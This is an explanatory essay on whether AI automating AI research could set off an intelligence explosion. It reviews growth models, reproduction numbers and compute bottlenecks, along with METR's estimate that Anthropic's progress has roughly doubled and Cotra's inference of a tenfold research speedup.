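In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord starts from an equation that economists often use for this kind of feedback:

rate of change of *A* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the capability or efficiency of AI, *k* is a constant, and *r* sets how strongly the rate at which *A* grows depends on its current level. If *r* is 0, *A* grows in a straight line. If *r* is 1, the rate is proportional to *A*, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, *A* passes every finite level before some fixed date. The economist Michael Kremer found this last pattern in population growth over the very long run of history, when larger populations grew faster.

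Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, so the quantity would grow without limit in that time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described this series in 1985, for AIs that do research and keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on.

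Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects *A* to become infinite. The equation must have stopped describing reality by the fixed date on which it makes *A* infinite. He also shows that progress can accelerate forever without such a date. If the rate is proportional to *A* × log *A*, *A* grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every moment.

### The returns parameter

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is about the case where AI does all the research. Its central quantity is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles.

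Suppose the number of chips is fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. If doubling the effort produces more than one further doubling of efficiency, each doubling takes less time than the last, but if it produces less than one, each takes longer.

Two effects determine the returns. Researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. Economists represent this by raising the amount of labor to an exponent λ (lambda) of at most 1. A second exponent, β (beta), measures how much harder ideas become to find. When AI does the research, the *r* in the growth equation is 1 + λ − β. The returns parameter is λ/β, and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

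If there is no duplication (λ = 1) and β is 0.68, the returns parameter is about 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the doublings take 6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months in total. If β is 1.32, the returns parameter is about 0.76 and each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last, so the process slows down.

| Each doubling takes | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) |
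|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as long as the last | 20 months | 27 months | just under 30 months |
| As long as the last | 30 months | 60 months | 120 months |
| 1.25 times as long as the last | 49 months | 200 months | 171 years |

The three courses eventually diverge widely, but after the first year they have completed about 2.3, 2.0 and 1.8 doublings, and measurements of AI capability are too rough to distinguish those reliably. Ord adds that the long-run outcome depends on how returns behave at levels nobody has reached yet, so measurements over a limited range can't determine it. Even monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not show that AI was heading for unlimited growth by a fixed date.

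The evidence from past research is mixed. In agriculture, semiconductors and most other fields, progress has slowed unless the number of researchers kept growing. Historical studies of software, including Eth and Davidson's, suggest the same pattern. But in the years they cover, better software did not add researchers. Forethought argues that if AI did add them, the evidence suggests this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

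These doublings are also doublings of efficiency, so each one allows more copies of the same AI researcher, or the same number of copies at lower cost. Ord calls this a labor explosion. He treats it as a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. However, a thousand mediocre researchers may not achieve as much as one brilliant researcher.

### How long each turn of the loop takes

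In the series that sums to 30 months, the tenth doubling takes about 24 days and the twentieth less than three days. A company would have to design, train and check a better system in that time.

Ord's main objection to the standard equation is that it treats improvement as continuous, while real feedback comes in turns that each take some minimum time. If a turn can never take less than a day, only finitely many fit into a year, and *A* stays finite however much each turn adds. For *A* to grow without limit by a fixed date, the time per turn must shrink quickly toward zero. If the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* of a year, even astronomically large gains per turn aren't enough, but if it takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year, small and dwindling gains can be.

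The shortest possible time for one round of improvement depends on what AI is improving. Ord estimates that a new generation of chipmaking technology takes decades and better pretraining takes months. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same.

Progress can still be extremely fast if each turn takes a minimum amount of time. If no doubling in the 0.8 series can take less than a month, the first nine doublings are unaffected and take 26 months. After that, efficiency doubles every month, which multiplies it about 4,000-fold a year. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, settles at a much faster exponential rate, and finally levels off.

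AI-driven research could level off for several reasons. Silicon chips and neural networks each have a maximum efficiency, though other designs might do better. Training data may be missing for some skills. The first automated researchers may be unable to get far beyond their starting point. Ord notes that discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume it would end only at the limits of intelligence, but it could stop well below them.

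### When does acceleration sustain itself?

AI companies have been adding researchers and chips very quickly, so their progress could accelerate even if the feedback loop of AI improving AI is too weak to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues when people stop adding labor and computing power. They show that automating all AI research would not guarantee this, since the automated researchers could still run into diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input.

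Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × response of research effort to better AI × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

Each measures how much one quantity rises, proportionally, when another does. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources used in AI research have both roughly tripled each year. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the score.

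They have almost no direct evidence on how much each extra point on the index raises research effort, so they calculate the increase needed to keep progress going, which is about 15% per point. At that rate, the 7 points from one tripling of efficiency would roughly triple research effort, just enough to produce the next tripling.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with Claude. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, they would have to be more than nine times as productive.

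Different assumptions could change the result of this comparison in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research resources still tripled each year, the threshold would then fall to between 7% and 8% per point, and 9% would exceed it. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster staff don't produce proportionally faster research. Resources may also have been growing faster than they assumed, which would lower the estimated returns and raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

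The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws on the same model but concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply only about 1.7 times (15/9). Part of the difference may come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers now. Technical workers in one survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that were true of AI researchers over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be about 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger, a range that overlaps Naam's.

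### Gain, hardening and delay

A physicist can tell whether a nuclear chain reaction will grow by counting how many new fissions each fission causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

reproduction number = share of the gain that survives × gain in research productivity / hardening

The gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of that gain is realized, because some AI-written work fails its tests, waits for review or never gets into the next model. Hardening is how fast further improvements become more difficult. If the number that combines these factors is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effects of the improvement fade.

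The reproduction number does not depend on how fast research is going. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the budget speeds up the feedback and the hardening equally. A company can therefore make very fast progress with a number below 1, and a loop that has just passed 1 may look like ordinary acceleration. Observers would need to measure whether each improvement makes the next one easier, which benchmark scores alone don't show.

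Delay limits the speed of the feedback even when the reproduction number is well above 1. If the number is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next model, its effect can grow by at most 20% every six months. More researchers or chips can't raise that limit unless they shorten the cycle.

Burtsev then simulates a field with a fixed ceiling on capability, where research gets harder as capability nears the ceiling. He places human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence at 80% of the way. His scenarios differ only in the gain from AI, and in all of them improvements take six months to feed back. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from his formula.

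| Scenario | Peak reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback from AI | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly self-amplifying | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates are meant as illustrations rather than forecasts. Burtsev took the 24 years from expert surveys and, because nobody has measured the gains, chose values that produce different kinds of behavior. The pattern is more informative than the dates. Stronger feedback shortens the time to human-level AI about fivefold, but it shortens the time from there to superintelligence 160-fold. Two people who roughly agree about when human-level AI will arrive could therefore disagree greatly about how much time people would have before superintelligence.

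The ceiling is fixed in every scenario, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. Progress made before then isn't lost, and a new scientific idea could raise the ceiling and start another period of self-amplification.

Measurements at one company may miss the danger. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements in-house and 0.4 at the other laboratory, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory's own reproduction number is 0.7, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 where improvements sustain themselves.

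### Will experiments run short of computing power?

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, so agents that think of ideas faster still have to wait for chips to test them. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. Whether scarce computing power stops the acceleration depends on how easily more or better researchers can make up for the shortage.

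Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is high when one input can easily replace another. The table uses a standard economic formula to show what happens if AI multiplies research labor while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. It assumes that labor and computing power are equally important at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 10 times the labor | Research speed with 1,000 times the labor |
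|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (labor replaces computing power poorly) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 (labor replaces computing power well) | 4.3 times | 266 times |

With ten times the labor, the speedups predicted under different assumptions about how much computing power limits research differ by little more than a factor of two. With a thousand times the labor, they range from modest to explosive. Early speedups are therefore weak evidence of whether computing power will later become a bottleneck.

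Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labor and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, labor can replace a lot of computing power. But if they have to test a method at nearly full size, each test needs more computing power as models grow.

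AI could also choose experiments better and so need fewer of them, though this wouldn't shorten the training runs that are still necessary. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

Some algorithms may also need more chips to be useful at all. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing power available for training. Beyond that level, AI researchers could keep discovering better algorithms, but capability would not rise until companies had more chips.

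Global AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, partly because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can also contribute to a self-sustaining acceleration. But spending can't outgrow the economy forever. A budget that began at 1% of world output and tripled every year would reach 81% after four years. Local opposition is another obstacle, with at least 20 American data center projects canceled in the first three months of 2026.

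If the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, AI could also improve the design and production of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* concludes that a loop through software, chip technology and chip production together is very likely to accelerate eventually. The chip loops are slower than the software loop because they require building factories, so people would probably have more time to react.

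### Harder ideas, scarce data and losses along the way

Even with plenty of chips, good ideas may become scarce. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit has cost more than the last. Their model of recursive AI improvement suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

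A blog series from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy compares designing machines to playing chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm, it grows roughly as *T* × log *T* over time *T*, barely faster than a straight line. But as Ord's chess example showed, whether returns look diminishing can depend on the scale.

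Some parts of AI research also have more room for improvement than others. Suppose half the cost of training goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, total cost falls to 55% of the original. If the first process becomes free, total cost falls only to 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt" because progress accelerates until the unimproved part accounts for most of the remaining cost. For the acceleration to last longer, AI would have to improve that part as well.

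Data may be one limit. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Companies can gain a lot by filtering poor material out of their training data, but probably only once. After that they need new material, such as practice tasks with answers that a computer can check. AI can help write those tasks. Researchers led by Anson Ho find that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data. If so, a data shortage would matter less.

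The shortage would probably be worst in fields where nobody can check answers automatically. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow areas such as mathematics and software than in everything at once. That would reduce the effect on the economy but not necessarily make the acceleration safe. Hacking could be among the fastest-advancing skills, because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded.

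In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to AI research but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He writes that a runaway loop has to be closed, so that models can keep improving themselves, and that it has to amplify itself and keep running without losing efficiency. He expects more waste and repetition as companies put more agents on a problem.

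Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, but people may not find a model with a lower test error more useful. Lambert says the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

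If an improvement has to pass through five stages and keeps 90% of its value at each, only 59% survives. In Burtsev's formula, a gain that was 1.5 times the hardening would then give a reproduction number of about 0.89, and the loop would fade. If each stage kept 95%, 77% of the value would survive and the reproduction number would be about 1.16. Small losses at each stage can therefore determine whether the loop fades, but engineers, or the agents themselves, may be able to reduce them.

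### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. His main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. Language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in the fall of 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in the field. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because people can check results and much of the progress comes from persistence and combining known ideas. He adds that AI already works at about ten times human speed and doesn't have to stop at night.

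Patel and Lambert disagree mainly about how much of AI research can be clearly scored. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment gives each of them some support, since the agents did very well on a problem with a score, but one of the agents' methods brought no clear gain in production training. A promising training method also still has to go through a long and expensive run, whereas a mathematical proof is finished once it passes the check.

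In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel grants that current models lack some basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, but he doesn't think this lack will stop them from automating AI research.

Naam's case against an imminent explosion, as Smith summarizes it, is that AI can automate only short pieces of research, returns are diminishing, progress needs exponentially more resources, and there is no sign of acceleration. The last claim now looks weak, since the evaluation organization METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, probably mostly because of AI. The other three could still be right, and any acceleration from AI could still fade. Naam himself expects extremely rapid progress and says he could be wrong, as many forecasters have been.

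Informed people still disagree widely about how likely an explosion is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Both think even a 20% chance calls for serious planning.

### A short burst or sustained growth

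Some of these limits mainly affect how fast AI improves, and others how far it can go. The time needed for a training run limits the rate, but companies can do one run after another for decades. What current methods can achieve limits the total gain, but AI might reach that limit in months. Scarce chips slow progress until someone builds more. So the skeptics could be right that the loop will run out, and AI could still improve too fast for people to manage before it does.

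Suppose AI speeds up research to ten times the old pace for three months, and then progress stops because the available ideas run out. The total gain is what would have taken 30 months at the old pace. If AI instead only doubles the pace but keeps that up for three years, the total gain is 72 months' worth.

| Time since the start | Gain from the burst (old-pace months) | Gain from sustained growth (old-pace months) |
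|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 2 |
| 3 months | 30 | 6 |
| 9 months | 30 | 18 |
| 15 months | 30 | 30 |
| 36 months | 30 | 72 |

The burst leaves much less time to respond than sustained growth does. If a dangerous capability would take 24 months to reach at the old pace, it would arrive in 2.4 months during the burst and in 12 months under sustained growth. People who need nine months to respond, as in the warning-time example, would be more than six months late in the burst and three months early under sustained growth.

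Three years of sustained growth at twice the old pace ends further ahead than the burst, by 42 months of progress at the old pace. If the dangerous capability lies 60 such months ahead, sustained growth reaches it after 30 months and the burst never does. People would then have plenty of warning, but they would need to use it while also dealing with other new capabilities, which would keep arriving at twice the old pace. After the burst, they could catch up because nothing new would be arriving.

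Progress might also return to the old pace after the burst instead of stopping. This path would stay ahead for 27 months, but by the end of the third year it would have fallen behind, with the equivalent of 63 months of progress at the old pace, against 72.

In his introduction to Naam's essay, Smith similarly expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027. If he is right, an explosion would mostly change when such AI arrives. But people would have far more time to respond if that progress were fast but steady over thirteen years than if it all happened in one.

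Nobody would know during a burst how long it would last. After one month at ten times the old pace, people would have seen ten months' worth of progress, but they could not tell from their measurements whether another 20 months' worth was coming or several hundred.

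## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

From mid-August to late October 2026, staff of the evaluation group METR worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was already speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they judge that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

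### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyze the data.

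Chan and Huamani (2026) report in an Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress might please investors, but it also supports Amodei's case for slowing down, so it is hard to say which result the company would have preferred.

The published estimate relies mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The warning-time examples use this 1.9 figure.

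That interval assumes METR analyzed the scores correctly. Other ways of analyzing them gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR puts the figure at about 2 but would not be surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3. The table applies some of these estimates to the earlier example, in which a danger is 12 months away at the old pace and a fix takes nine months.

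| Estimate | Rate relative to the old pace | Progress in a year (old-pace months) | Warning time | When the fix arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest across analysis choices | 1.1 | 13.2 | 10.9 months | 1.9 months early |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 16.8 | 8.6 months | 0.4 months late |
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 22.8 | 6.3 months | 2.7 months late |
| Highest across analysis choices | 2.9 | 34.8 | 4.1 months | 4.9 months late |

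The fix arrives late in every row except the top one, so much of the disagreement about the size of the speedup doesn't affect whether people would act in time. The assumed nine-month response time matters at least as much as the speedup.

METR offers two possible reasons the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was and 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.9 could still be about right.

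The estimate also depends on models that the public has never seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that outsiders who see only Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That reading no longer works once the newer internal models are included, because they showed the company's staff steadily faster progress. Including them also raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

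Anthropic had reached a similar figure itself but was more cautious in public. In an August report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and it matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling.

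### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, also uses 1.7.

The cause doesn't change how much warning people get today, but it affects what to expect next. The gains from a new training method eventually run out, whereas AI may help researchers more as it improves.

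METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. One candidate is the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. By April 2026, three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and Epoch AI attributes that acceleration to reasoning models.

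In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly thinks that part of the speedup came from reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which made progress easier without more research effort. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, so METR's baseline already includes their first year. Reasoning models can explain the later acceleration only if companies got much more out of them after October 2025.

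METR's reasons for the 80% are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

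METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which ones depended on the missing evidence. Readers still have to rely on METR's judgment more than it thinks ideal. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR is concerned it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

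Publishing everything might not settle the question either. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain. But publication would at least let other experts check whether 80% was a reasonable guess. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

### From twice the progress to ten times the research speed

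Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She estimates their speedup at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

She starts from effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. When two growing quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates add. Let *c* be the growth rate of training computation and *a* that of algorithmic efficiency before the speedup. If total growth doubles while *c* stays the same, algorithms must improve faster by a factor of

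(2 × (*a* + *c*) − *c*) / *a* = 2 + *c*/*a*

Cotra estimates that the factor is 3 if computation previously contributed as much as algorithms, and 2.5 if it contributed half as much. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra next assumes that labor and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so research speed is proportional to the square root of their product. (This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1 in the earlier table.) If computing power for experiments grows only as fast as it did before, labor has to increase by the square of the gain in research speed. A two- to threefold gain therefore takes four to nine times as much labor.

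Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Companies used to make up for this by hiring people and buying chips, but their human workforce is still growing at roughly the old rate. AI's help must therefore keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. As a hypothetical example, suppose each advance takes 10% more labor than the last, and researchers are five advances ahead of where they would have been. The next advance then takes about 1.6 times as much labor (1.1^5), so a sixfold speedup would have to grow to nearly tenfold. Cotra estimates "maybe" 10 and thinks the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

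A tenfold speedup in this sense is a bigger gain than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work per hour as one. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which researchers experience ten days for each day that passes outside.

The result depends heavily on how important labor is compared with computing power. The table shows the labor needed before allowing for harder ideas.

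| Required gain in research speed | Labor counts twice as much as computing power | Equal importance (Cotra) | Labor counts half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 2.5 times | 4 times | 6.3 times | 15.6 times |
| 3 times | 5.2 times | 9 times | 27 times |

Computing power for experiments may also have grown faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this is a likely cause of the acceleration, since METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* computation. If researchers had twice as much computing power for experiments as on the old trend, the acceleration would have required only 2 to 4.5 times as much labor, rather than 4 to 9. Outsiders can't choose between these ranges without knowing how fast Anthropic's computing power for experiments has grown.

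### Do other measurements agree?

Cotra notes that her estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. Earlier, in March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real gain at that time was somewhat lower.

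People tend to misjudge how much AI has sped up research. In a May review, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Someone could honestly report four times the output even if AI was much less useful than that, for example because much of the extra output was less important.

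Cotra's formula gives a rough check on the poll. In one of their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that by May, AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.2 times what it was before. If algorithms and training computation used to contribute equally, algorithms would have had to improve 1.4 times as fast (2 × 1.2 − 1). That takes about twice as much labor (1.4^2 = 1.96), or half of what the staff had reported in March. The twelvefold reports may be inflated too, so they support Cotra's estimate only weakly.

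Anthropic's code output also suggests at least a twofold speedup. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as good as before, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. As a simple illustration of Kwa's reasoning, suppose coding has a weight of one third in research output and everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then doubles research output (8^(1/3) = 2).

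The assumption of equal quality may be wrong. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Some of the additional code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they probably did not move research on the next model forward by four years.

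#### Tasks with a score

Anthropic's most dramatic figure comes from a test it runs on every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

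Mythos Preview is superhuman at this task, but people had already chosen the goal and decided how to measure success. Even perfect performance would have a limited effect on research as a whole. If researchers spent a fifth of their time on such work and AI reduced that time to zero, they would finish their projects only 1.25 times as fast.

Much of the evidence for the acceleration relies on test scores, which can be misleading. The AECI mostly reflects tasks with clear answers, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR is uncertain how closely its scores track broader abilities. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed a standard software benchmark's tests.

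Benchmarks can also understate progress, and could make it look slower just as it speeds up. Anthropic's are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that there is little room to show further gains. After testing public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

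#### Choosing what to study

AI is weaker at deciding which research to do. The July 2026 case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found that agents did poorly when they had to choose a research direction and revise it as results came in. METR also concluded that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life," suggesting that it might do so soon.

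In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, but the company had deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, judged the alternatives. The result shows that Claude improved, but not that it has better judgment than researchers on a typical day.

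AI could still speed up research a lot despite these weaknesses. When agents can test ten ideas in the time it once took to test one, people can choose directions less carefully and still make faster progress. But as agents take over the rest of the work, people's choices of direction will limit progress more, unless AI also gets better at making them.

#### Discoveries

Discoveries are another kind of evidence. In an August 2026 entry in METR's notes, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. Unlike a benchmark score, a count of discoveries has no ceiling and doesn't require anyone to design a test in advance.

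Counting discoveries has its own problems. For example, recorded software flaws roughly doubled in 2026, but people were also searching harder. A wave of proofs in mathematics also doesn't show that companies are building better AI faster. Discoveries of more efficient algorithms are more relevant, but AI companies have a commercial reason to keep their best ones secret.

### What happens if the speedup compounds?

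Cotra calculates that a "naive extrapolation" of the loop between better AI and faster research leads to superintelligence within a year. The amount of progress in that year would depend on how quickly research speeds up. The table starts from twice the old pace of research.

| Pace over the next year | Gain in a year (old-pace months) |
|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 24 |
| Doubles over the year | 35 |
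| Doubles every six months | 52 |
| Doubles every three months | 130 |

After one month, the slowest and fastest of these paths would differ by only a quarter of an old-pace month, which no benchmark could detect. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same point in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where small changes in the acceleration can dramatically shift the dates in forecasts of AI progress. The extrapolation also requires knowing how far away superintelligence is, which nobody has measured in old-pace months or any other unit.

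Davidson finds the evidence strong for one conclusion that people have drawn from METR's result, that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He has changed his mind only moderately about another, that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even without more computing power.

He divides the feedback loop into three links:

- **Better AI adds research labor.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in the amount of useful work AI could do.
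- **More labor speeds up research.** Progress roughly doubled without hitting a shortage of computing power, which rules out the view that labor hardly helps on its own. But computing power could still become a bottleneck later.
- **More research improves AI.** The gains from reinforcement learning suggest that this link is slightly stronger than he had believed.

The evidence for the middle link depends on where the extra research effort came from. Davidson assumes that computing power grew no faster than before, so the speedup must have come from labor. If Tadepalli is right about computing power for experiments, some of the speedup came from additional experiments, and METR's result is weaker evidence about whether labor can replace computing power.

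The feedback would also weaken if better algorithms helped only in larger models. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against an early shortage. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

Tadepalli also questions whether automated AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence. People who expect a slow transition often think AI would need data from outside AI research that will take time to collect. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings give these people little reason to change their minds.

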